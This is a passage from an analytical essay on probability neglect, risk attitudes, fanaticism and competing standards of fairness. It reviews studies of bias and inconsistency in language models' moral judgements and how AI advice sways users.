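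People can also give a small risk too little weight. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, or about two a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to roughly 1 percent.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scale neglect is a related tendency to give little weight to how many people or animals an outcome affects. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

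Critics noticed that the questionnaire also gave these numbers as percentages of the whole bird population, and even the largest was only about 2 percent, so respondents may have thought all three losses were small. They may also have treated the question as a request for a donation, and people often donate what they can afford without working out a price per bird. Later surveys on other environmental questions often found that people would pay more to protect more. The bird study is therefore weaker evidence of a general failure than its fame suggests.

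*Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) offers a possible explanation for the cases where the failure is real. When people value something by calculation, each addition counts about as much as the last, but the amount matters much less when they value it by feeling. For example, a picture of one oil-soaked bird may produce nearly all the feeling that 200,000 birds would.

Probability neglect and scale neglect are easy to confuse because both distort estimates of the expected number of deaths from a danger, which is the chance that it happens multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Probability neglect distorts the first factor and scale neglect the second. Sunstein points out that a yearly risk of one in 100,000 will probably kill nobody in a group of 100 people but about 2,000 people a year in a population of 200 million.

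### The plant and the junctions

Suppose a city can afford one of two safety programmes for the next ten years. An old chemical plant has a 1 percent chance of exploding in that time, which would kill 1,000 people living nearby. The city could make the plant safe, or it could rebuild several road junctions where 15 people will otherwise die.

| Programme | Chance of the deaths without it | Deaths if they occur | Expected deaths prevented |
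|---|---|---|---|
| Make the plant safe | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Rebuild the junctions | Near certain | 15 | 15 |

An adviser that compares expected deaths would recommend the junctions. The user, a city official who has just watched a film about a similar explosion, prefers the plant. The official may have made one of two mistakes, or none.

The official may believe that the chance of an explosion is 5 percent, which would make the plant programme worth 50 expected lives. This is a factual mistake, and the film may have caused it by making explosions easy to recall. The adviser can show the official the engineers' report. If the official accepts the 1 percent figure and switches to the junctions, no moral question arises.

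Alternatively, the official may know the figure but fail to use it because the images from the film have crowded it out. This is probability neglect proper. Sunstein admits that it is hard to tell from a mistaken belief in practice, but a mistaken belief is less likely when people have the correct figure in front of them. The adviser could then ask what the official would do if the chance were 10 percent, or 0.001 percent. Judged by expected deaths, the answer should change at 1.5 percent, where each programme would save an expected 15 lives. An official who chooses the plant every time may agree that the chance should have made a difference. The adviser has then corrected something the official accepts as a mistake, without saying how much the chance should matter.

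But the official may have thought about the 1 percent and still prefer the plant. Perhaps the official would choose the junctions if the chance were 0.1 percent, but thinks that losing 1,000 neighbours in one night would destroy the community in a way that 15 separate accidents would not. To call this an error, the adviser must assume that every expected death counts the same, however the deaths are grouped. The engineers' report cannot justify that assumption, because it is a moral one.

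The adviser's table may also leave out the harm done by fear. Sunstein points out that fear is unpleasant in itself and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so reducing it can justify some spending if reassurance doesn't work. He also thinks that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can put a probability on it. If the engineers' 1 percent is little more than a guess, the official may be right to give it less weight than it has in the table.

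### Extra weight for the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in 2013 that could defend the official. In her view, a rational person may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as about their average. For an option with two possible outcomes, the theory gives this value:

value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person gives extra weight to the worse outcome.

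Suppose the official counts each death as −1 and uses r(p) = p². Rebuilding the junctions leaves a 99 percent chance of no explosion, so its value is −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000, or −19.9. Making the plant safe is better, because it leaves 15 certain road deaths and so has a value of −15. If the chance of an explosion were only 0.1 percent, rebuilding the junctions would be better, at about −2 against −15. The official therefore takes probability into account, but doesn't weight outcomes in proportion to it.

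A defender of expected value can reply by imagining 100 cities with the same choice. Rebuilding all their junctions would save 1,500 people, while making all their plants safe would prevent one explosion on average and save 1,000. If every city were as cautious as the official, 500 more people would die on average. Still, one city makes this choice once, and its officials may think their duty to their own residents matters more than the average result across many cities.

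### People with names

Some philosophers would consider what each person stands to lose before adding anything up. The question has come up in debates about whether to spend HIV money on treating people who are already ill or on preventing new infections. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued in 2009 that because all lives have equal worth, there is no sound moral reason to put treatment first if prevention would save more people. The philosopher Johann Frick challenges this argument in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

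Frick has defended ex ante contractualism, the view that a policy must be justifiable to each person given that person's prospects beforehand. Suppose a health service can either treat 100 patients who will otherwise die or run a campaign that lowers the risk of death for each of a million people by one in 5,000. The campaign would save 200 people on average. But each patient faces near-certain death without treatment, while going without the campaign only slightly raises each member of the public's risk. If we compare claims one person at a time, the patients' claims are much stronger.

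Critics prefer to judge by what eventually happens to people. About 200 members of the public will die without the campaign, and each of them will lose as much as a patient would. Zameska discusses a similar principle, called Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Frick's view also makes the answer depend on what people happen to know. If a test could identify the 200 in advance, their claims would become as strong as the patients', and they would outnumber the patients two to one, even though the test would not change how many people die.

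A preference for identified people can also arise simply because they are more vivid than statistics. An adviser could check for this by removing the photographs and names while keeping each person's risk the same. If the preference for treatment disappears, it probably came from those details. If it remains, the person may hold a view like Frick's, which correcting their arithmetic would not refute.

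This view could support the city official too. Each of the 1,000 people near the plant faces a 1 percent chance of death. If the 15 road deaths are spread evenly over 150,000 residents, each resident's risk from the junctions is only one in 10,000. The people near the plant therefore have the strongest individual claims, even though fixing the junctions would save more lives on average.

### Chances too small to count

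Expected value theory becomes harder to defend when the chances are tiny and the stakes enormous. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor choosing which of two charities to give $2,000. One will certainly use the money to save a person from malaria. The other is researching a way to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the donation has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research, even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

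The example works even with finite stakes. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any tiny probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Most people find this absurd, and several philosophers have proposed ignoring sufficiently small probabilities to avoid it.

Bradley Monton bases his case on the shortness of life. Nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble until it succeeds, so a person who cares how their life actually goes has little reason to take it. The common argument that maximising expected value works out best over many repeated choices therefore doesn't support taking such a gamble. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions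 of countless people, and a gamble that fails for nearly all of them may still succeed for someone.

Nick Smith argues that people cannot assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. With that margin, a rule that lets people ignore outcomes with no chance of happening also lets them ignore outcomes with a chance below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin too, which would let people ignore chances below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith prefers a version in which the threshold can change. When a gamble has a finite number of outcomes, the threshold can be set below the probability of the least likely one, so this version does not rule out fanaticism.

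A fixed threshold also misses small risks that add up, as the seat belt example shows. Someone who ignores any risk below one in a million will ignore the risk of each car trip, and so will never consider the 1 percent risk over a lifetime. To avoid this, the threshold would have to apply to whole plans rather than single acts, and then somebody must decide where one plan ends and another begins.

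Ignoring small chances wouldn't help the city official. A 1 percent chance is far above any reasonable threshold for a city, and ignoring it would remove the case for the plant. Buchak's theory can favour the plant, whereas a high enough threshold would favour the junctions, so an adviser couldn't offer "departing from expected value" as a single alternative.

### What it costs to refuse the long shot

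Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to conclusions even harder to accept than fanaticism itself. The simplest argument, which Wilkinson credits to Nicholas Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better. Saving vastly more lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. To stop the sequence, someone must say that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in the chance of success.

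One way to say this is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. Suppose the score for an outcome is x/(x + 1), where x is the total value in the history of the world. The score never reaches 1, however large x becomes, so a tiny chance of an enormous prize can never add much. But the ceiling has a strange side effect. The table gives the average scores of two options, depending on how much value the past already contains:

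| Value already in the past | One more unit for certain | 50% chance of three more units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.909 | 0.912 |

The certain gain ranks higher in the first row and the gamble ranks higher in the second, although the choice changes exactly the same things in both. Wilkinson objects that a donor using such a rule might have to study ancient Egypt before deciding what to do today. Rules that avoid this problem have other flaws. If they also rank gambles the same way when all the stakes double, they can make a huge difference in value depend on an imperceptible difference in probability.

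Wilkinson also uses probability neglect to explain why fanaticism seems absurd. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. If intuitions about small chances are this poor, he argues, they are weak evidence against fanaticism. This is a fair warning, but errors about fingerprints do not show that it is always an error to refuse a gamble with a tiny chance of success, since the person who refuses the one-in-10¹⁰⁰ gamble may have understood how small the chance was.

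The dispute is still open. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining problems too. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If Tarsney is right, an AI adviser could seldom call someone irrational just for accepting or refusing a long shot, though it could still ask whether they had understood the odds.

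### How to test a language model

In *The Morality of Probability*, O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 18 dilemmas, each in a short, medium and long version, with five possible outcomes that represented different moral outlooks. The models ranked the outcomes and scored them from 0 to 100. Outcomes that expressed care for others averaged 88.6, while libertarian ones averaged 61.0. Despite its title, the study varied the topic, length and moral outlook but not the probability of an outcome, so the scores cannot show whether a model neglects probability.

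A direct test could use the plant and the junctions. Researchers would vary the chance of an explosion from 10 percent down to 0.001 percent and describe the explosion either plainly or vividly, much as Sunstein did with cancer. The two descriptions should be equally long, because O'Doherty and colleagues found that a dilemma's length affected the models' scores. Both should mention the same injuries, so that the vivid version does not describe a worse death.

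A model that counts every expected death equally would switch from the plant to the junctions when the chance fell below 1.5 percent. A model that followed Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² would switch at about 0.75 percent. Researchers can find signs of neglect without deciding which switching point is right. If the switching point drops when the description becomes vivid, the model is responding to the wording. If the model chooses the plant even at 0.001 percent, it may not be using the probability at all.

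## When is a judgement of fairness biased?

No one can measure what a fair settlement would be, whereas engineers can estimate the chance that a chemical plant will explode. Researchers still describe judgements of fairness as biased, and they mean three different things by it: favouring oneself, favouring people for a trait such as race or sex, and insisting on equal treatment when unequal treatment would do more good. Most people would be embarrassed to find the first two in themselves, but many would defend the third as a matter of principle.

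### Which side are you on?

In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis described two people who had worked on the same task, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants said what the ten-hour worker should get. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that participants who were told they had worked the ten hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair on average, while those told it was someone else thought $30.29 was. The same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal pay would give $25. Both rules have sensible defenders, so neither average is plainly wrong. But the hours were the same in both versions, and people leaned further towards the hourly rate when they stood to gain from it.

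Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues found a similar tendency in a series of experiments about a lawsuit. One student plays a motorcyclist who is suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), each student then writes down, before negotiating, what settlement would be fair "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". They also guess what a judge who read the same file awarded, and earn a small bonus if they come within $5,000. They then have half an hour to agree, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes that pass without a settlement. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

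In the 1993 version of the experiment, the motorcyclists' average guess of the judge's award was $14,527 higher than the drivers', and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. If there is one fair sum, the students' judgements of it were wrong by an average of at least half the $17,709 gap, or about $8,900. The reasoning is the same as for contradictory answers to a reworded question.

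A further experiment in 1995 varied only whether the students learned their roles before or after reading the file. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 72 percent settled, compared with 94 percent of those who learned them afterwards. The two sides disagreed about what was fair only if they had known their roles while reading. This suggests that people notice and remember the evidence that helps them. Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, because students who learned their roles late had just as much to gain from a good settlement.

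The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication a success, partly because the students' self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference in settlements. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a similar bias, but real negotiators may say what suits their strategy, and nobody assigned them to sides at random.

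Babcock and her colleagues also found a way to reduce the disagreement. They asked half of a new group of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 percent. In earlier work, telling participants about the bias had no effect. The participants expected their opponents to show it but thought they themselves were immune.

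An AI adviser might therefore help more by asking for the weak points in a user's case than by warning the user about bias. But the evidence comes from only 49 pairs, and besides being asked for weaknesses, the students were told that judges' rulings often disappoint both sides, which gave them a direct reason to change their guesses. The reported improvement is also in predicting the judge's ruling, which has a right answer. Someone could learn to predict an award of $30,000 and still think that $60,000 would be fair.

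### Choosing between strangers

People with nothing to gain can still favour one kind of person over another. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, looked for such preferences in nine language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They used four dilemmas, each with three strangers:

- A driver on a snowy night has room for one passenger.
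- A fishing boat has room for one of three people in the sea.
- A hot air balloon will crash unless one person goes over the side.
- A car with no brakes must hit one of three people.

Each dilemma gave the model almost no information about the strangers except one or two traits, drawn from seven categories: age, gender, dress, skin colour, race, looks and disability. The categories form 28 sets, counting each one alone and each pair. The study collected 50 answers from each model for every set in every dilemma, or 5,600 per model and 50,400 in total.

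All nine models showed preferences. Overall, they favoured people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled, and disfavoured people described as "Luxury", "Yellow", "Unpleasant-looking" or "Non-disabled". The open models, which anyone can download, more strongly favoured Black, African, disabled and androgynous people. In the two dilemmas about whom to harm, the closed models tended to spare people who were good-looking, modestly dressed or masculine.

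Xu and colleagues count these preferences as bias because they consider the traits irrelevant to the decisions. They drew partly on anti-discrimination laws, such as Britain's Equality Act 2010. By their standard, an unbiased model that had to choose would pick each description about equally often. Somebody has to get the seat, so a single choice isn't evidence of bias, but a pattern over many trials can be.

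The objection that a trait is irrelevant is convincing for race and looks, but weaker for disability and age. A disabled person may be in more danger on a snowy road, and an eight-year-old in the sea may tire sooner than an adult. Some models replied that they would give the lift to whoever needed help most, which Xu and colleagues recorded as a failure to pick anyone. A model that applied the same principle and picked the disabled person as probably the one most in need would count as biased. The Equality Act itself allows people to treat disabled people more favourably than others.

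Some of the preferences may reflect the order of the options rather than the people described. Xu and colleagues kept the wording of their prompts fixed and do not mention shuffling the options. In their list of traits, "Modest", "Black" and "Good-looking" each come first in their category, while "Luxury", "Yellow" and "Unpleasant-looking" come last. In the balloon scenario, the models mostly threw out "Luxury" and "70", both last in their categories. In the car scenario, they mostly hit "Modest" and "8", both first. If the prompts followed the order of the list, models that chose by position would produce much of this pattern. Oh and Demberg found a similar bias in a small model, which nearly always chose the option labelled (B). Position would not explain the preference for disabled people, because "Disabled" comes last. Shuffling the options would show how much the other preferences depend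 on position.

Xu and colleagues calculated each preference only from answers that named someone, which adds to the doubt. If a model declined to answer eight times out of ten and named the Black passenger the other two times, its preference for that passenger would be 100 percent. Models declined most often when the strangers differed in gender, colour or race, so the figures for those traits are based on the fewest answers.

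### A better test for half the people

A person who ignores everyone's traits and gains nothing from a decision can still be accused of bias for valuing equality too much. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two ways of screening a population for colon cancer, each of which would use up the same budget.

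| Test | Who gets it | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and less effective | Everyone | 1,000 |
| More expensive and more effective | Half of the population | 1,100 |

Fifty-six percent of prospective jurors, 53 percent of medical ethicists and 41 percent of experts in medical decision-making chose to give everyone the cheaper test. Most of those who did said it was fairer. Fewer thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that saving 100 more lives was not enough to justify it.

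Jonathan Baron, one of the researchers, argued in 1994 that people who knowingly accept worse consequences for the sake of a rule are usually applying it beyond the cases where it works, which would make this choice a mistake. Equal division works very well when everyone benefits to the same degree, as with slices of a cake, and it protects people from officials who would favour their friends. On Baron's account, people who apply it to the screening tests have lost sight of the rule's purpose, much as Sunstein's car buyers did when judging the air bag.

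Baron has also looked for more ordinary errors behind people's dislike of such calculations. The state of Oregon once ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness to decide what its public insurance would cover, and the list failed immediately. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) traces part of the conflict between such rankings and intuition to the prominence effect, a tendency to let the most striking feature of a choice outweigh the others. "Everyone gets tested" is more striking than a difference between 1,000 and 1,100, but a feature can be striking because it matters.

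An egalitarian would say that this one does. If the two halves of the population face the same risk, the cheaper test saves 500 people in each half, while the better test saves 1,100 people in the half that gets it and nobody in the other. Egalitarians can argue that people with an equal claim on a public budget should all get something from it, even if that means saving 100 fewer lives overall. They may be wrong, but they have not forgotten what the rule is for, because they see equal treatment as part of its purpose.

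Preferring the cheaper test is harder to defend if a lottery decides who gets the better one. Suppose the lottery is fair and the population is 200,000. Each person then has a 0.55 percent chance that screening will save their life, compared with 0.5 percent under the cheaper test, so the lottery raises everyone's chance equally. The lottery would be better on Frick's view, which compares people's prospects beforehand. Someone who still prefers the cheaper test must care about what people actually receive, as well as about their chances.

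An adviser could use the lottery to find out what a user objects to. A user who feared favouritism should be satisfied by a fair draw. The adviser could also raise the number of lives at stake from 1,100 to 1,500 or 1,900. If the user never switches, the adviser can ask whether any number would be enough. A user who answers "no" has stated an extreme principle rather than made a reasoning error.

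Even an adviser that valued equality would need to know who should be equal to whom. Ubel (2000), in *Are preferences for equity over efficiency in health care allocation*, describes the population in the earlier study as people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Giving all of them the cheaper test makes them equal to each other but does not narrow the gap between them and richer people who can buy the better one.

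### Why "remove the unfairness" has no single meaning

Two standards of equal treatment can also conflict. American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended at about the same rate.

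The conflict arises because the groups had different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). In an invented example with two groups of 100 people, tools X and Y each mark some people as high risk.

| | Tool X, group A | Tool X, group B | Tool Y, group A | Tool Y, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
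| Reoffenders the tool misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Others the tool wrongly marks as high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

With tool X, a high-risk rating means a 60 percent chance of reoffending in either group, but people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get that rating in group A as in group B. Tool Y makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but its high-risk rating means a 75 percent chance of reoffending in group A and a 43 percent chance in group B. A judge who treated everyone with that rating alike would be too harsh on group B. Someone told to remove the unfairness from either tool might therefore want the other. A third person might object that both tools rate more people in group A as high-risk, and ask for equal numbers.

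Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that better programming cannot solve this. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In a group of N people, the tool correctly marks (1 − m)pN. For each correct mark it makes (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong marks by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

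false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the false alarm rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, which came from one county in Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If v and m had been equal across the groups, the false alarm rate would therefore have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed fewer of the Black defendants who reoffended.

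Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three requirements:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that of the people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
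- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to all three only if it comes close to one of these exceptions. The proof does not depend on how the score is produced, so it also applies to human judges. Chouldechova's formula for high-risk ratings allows one more exception. A tool that never wrongly rated anyone high-risk would have a false alarm rate of zero in both groups, even if it missed some reoffenders.

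Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of the requirements over the others, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on whom the score should protect and what happens to people who get a high one. If a high score keeps people in jail, a false alarm jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, which is a strong reason to spread that risk evenly. If a high score gets people a place on a programme that helps them find work, those the tool misses have the most to complain about. Equalising error rates is also not always an improvement, since wrongly marking another 24 people in group B would equalise tool X's false alarm rates without helping anyone in group A.

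The base rates may themselves be unfair. Courts usually learn that someone has reoffended because the police made an arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher recorded rate for the same behaviour, and a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

### Swapping roles and names

A swap test changes who is involved in a case and keeps everything else the same. Swapping roles is a good way to detect self-serving judgements. A researcher can describe the accident to a language model as the motorcyclist's adviser and then as the driver's, and compare its judgements of fairness. Testing a person is harder, because people cannot forget which side they are on. An adviser could instead show them a similar dispute in which someone like them is on the other side.

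The role test works only if the judge's own position has no bearing on what is fair. That is a safe assumption for the accident, where the students were supposed to answer as a neutral third party, but less so for a mother who would rescue her own child before a stranger's. If she became the other child's mother, she would rescue that child instead, and so fail a crude swap test for bias. Yet she may be applying one rule to every parent, that they may put their own children first.

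Swapping names or other traits can detect a preference for one kind of person, provided that the researcher also shuffles the options and repeats the unchanged question to see how often the answer varies anyway. The test assumes that the trait is irrelevant and that nothing relevant changes with it. Both assumptions hold for race when the question is whom to rescue from the sea. Changing an eight-year-old into a 70-year-old, however, also changes how well the person can swim and how many years they have left, so a different answer may be justified. Names pose a milder version of this problem, because they can suggest age or class as well as race.

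A trait can also influence a decision without appearing in it, as it does through postal codes in the kidney method. Suppose tool X never sees which group a person belongs to and works only from past arrests. Changing the group on someone's file would not affect their rating, so the tool would pass the swap test even though its false alarm rate would still be four times as high in group A.

Swapping the two halves of the population would expose a person who wants the cheaper test only when their own town would miss out on the better one. But no swap can show whether someone values equality too much. A person who wants the cheaper test wherever they live will give the same answer after the swap, and so will a person who always chooses to save the extra 100 people.

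## Is a less biased adviser a better adviser?

An adviser could still give bad advice even if rewording the question, swapping the names or reordering the options never changed its answer. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a March 2026 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Vittoria Dentella, Marco Marelli and Luca Rinaldi go further and ask whether developers should be removing cognitive biases from language models at all.

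### Correcting a bias towards what?

In their view, developers who remove these biases make two doubtful assumptions: that the biases do no good, and that a model without them would be neutral. To challenge the second assumption, they imagine a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn left and hit one person instead. A car with a bias towards inaction would keep going. Whoever corrects that bias must decide what the car should do, and turning to save the larger group reflects a moral view just as much as carrying on does.

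A correction therefore needs a defence, though there may be a good one. Most people favour the turn in similar cases, and they could be right. The more practical worry is how users will see the corrected model. People already tend to trust automated tools too much, and Dentella and colleagues fear that they will mistake "bias-free" for "neutral".

They contrast cognitive biases with social stereotypes, which they say nearly everyone wants to reduce and developers can reduce by balancing the training data. This makes stereotypes sound easier to deal with than they are. Everyone in the dispute over COMPAS opposed racial unfairness, but they still had to choose which error rates to equalise.

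### Shortcuts that suit their surroundings

The case against the first assumption draws on the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who has argued since the 1990s that a shortcut is good or bad only in relation to the environment where people use it. In one of his studies with Daniel Goldstein, American and German students said which city had more inhabitants, San Diego or San Antonio. About two-thirds of the Americans got it right, and so did all of the Germans. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, and guessed that the city they recognised was the larger one. The guess worked because large cities tend to be better known. (San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego, so the same shortcut would now fail.)

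In 2009, Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton gave a more general explanation that divides error into bias and noise. A simple rule ignores much of the evidence, which makes it biased but also makes its answers vary less from sample to sample. A more flexible method may have no bias but fit chance patterns in the evidence. Suppose the rule has a bias of 2 and noise of 1, while the flexible method has no bias and noise of 3. The average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5 for the rule and 0² + 3² = 9 for the flexible method, so the biased rule is more accurate.

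Even a framing effect can be sensible. A doctor may say that 90 percent of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 10 percent die, because the treatment compares well with the alternatives. A patient who is reassured by that wording has picked up a real hint about how good the treatment is. In the disease problem, the wording gave no hint about which programme was better.

Gigerenzer has also applied the idea to moral behaviour. One of his examples is the rule "if there is a default, do nothing about it", which produces many organ donors under an opt-out law and few under an opt-in law. In a 2003 comparison by Eric Johnson and Goldstein, only 12 percent of people counted as willing donors in Germany, which had an opt-in law, compared with nearly everyone in Austria, which had an opt-out law.

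Whether the shortcut serves people well in Austria depends on whether more donors are worth having and whether silence should count as consent. Unlike the question about the two cities, these questions cannot be settled by a census. Dentella and colleagues consider keeping only the biases that perform well in the real world, but point out that somebody would have to decide what counts as performing well.

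### Contradictions help nobody

A good reply in favor of correcting bias is that an adviser should be consistent. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement" for an adviser. A model doesn't help someone whose roommate is in trouble if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. What the person does will depend on which question they happened to type.

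Some ways of correcting for this bias favour neither side. Software could ask the model the question in both forms, shuffle the options, and tell the user when the answers conflict. The user would then learn that the model's answer depends on how the question is asked, without anyone having to decide whether the roommate matters more than the call.

The reply fails when the adviser has to give a single answer, because always saying "leave" or always saying "stay" would remove the contradiction. Lee and colleagues' step-by-step instruction, for instance, made models less likely to choose inaction twice but more likely to choose action twice. A consistent adviser can also do more damage than an erratic one. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the same dilemma, one answer is right, and 200 of them will follow whatever advice they get. An adviser that answers at random misleads about 100 of them,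 while a consistent adviser misleads either none or all 200.

### Two errors that partly cancel

Correcting an error can make a decision worse if that error was offsetting another one. Suppose a donor can pay for flood relief abroad, which would save 100 people, or for a project at home. After a week of alarming news reports, the donor believes the relief would save 200. But the donor also gives each person abroad only 0.4 times the weight of a neighbour. Assume for now that everyone should count equally, so that this discount is an error too.

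| What the adviser corrects | Score for flood relief | If the home project saves 60 | If the home project saves 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | Flood relief (right) | Home project (right) |
| Only the number | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | Home project (40 fewer saved) | Home project (right) |
| Only the weight | 200 × 1 = 200 | Flood relief (right) | Flood relief (50 fewer saved) |
| Both | 100 × 1 = 100 | Flood relief (right) | Home project (right) |

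If neither error is corrected, the donor chooses wrongly only when the home project would save between 80 and 100 people. Correcting only the number widens that range to between 40 and 100, and correcting only the weight moves it to between 100 and 200.

The two corrections also need different kinds of support, because relief workers can supply the number but the weight is a moral matter. A cautious developer might therefore build an adviser that corrects facts and leaves values alone (the second row of the table). If many donors made both errors, this adviser would move money away from distant people whenever the home project would save between 40 and 80 people.

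If we don't assume that everyone should count equally, a donor who thinks, after reflection, that people have much stronger duties to their neighbours is wrong only about the number. For that donor, the second row shows the fully corrected decision, and the home project that saves 60 is the right choice. So whether the adviser made things better or worse depends on whether everyone should count equally, which is the question it was meant to avoid.

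In 2011, Kahneman described two biases that he thought gave some protection against each other. People who plan projects tend to be too optimistic about the results, but fear of loss makes them too cautious about starting. An adviser that corrected only the optimism could leave its users too timid to start a project.

### What advice does to people

This matters more if people follow the advice, and Krügel and colleagues found early evidence that they do. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of six such answers to Americans who were about to judge either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem. The advice shifted judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version.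 Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

The size of the effect is less certain. Of 1,851 participants, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 who could later correctly identify the advice and its source. These people had probably paid the most attention to it. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) followed up with 1,925 people and again found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. Some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions.

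*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a German doctoral dissertation with four studies, found no consistent advantage for either human or AI advisers. In the first study, 1,168 people, mostly students, judged sacrificial dilemmas with advice from an AI, the same advice from a human expert, or no advice. Advice to respect a moral rule increased the odds that people would choose to do so by about 75 percent, whichever adviser gave it. For a typical dilemma in Wolff's statistical model, this raised the probability from roughly 42 to 56 percent. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect.

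If that asymmetry is general, an adviser that corrected people equally in both directions would still push them towards rules overall, because they would accept more of the corrections in that direction. But it may not be general. In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were clearly more willing to accept it than people who read an argument against it. However, the experiment had no group without advice, so the difference could have come mostly from the arguments against the sacrifice.

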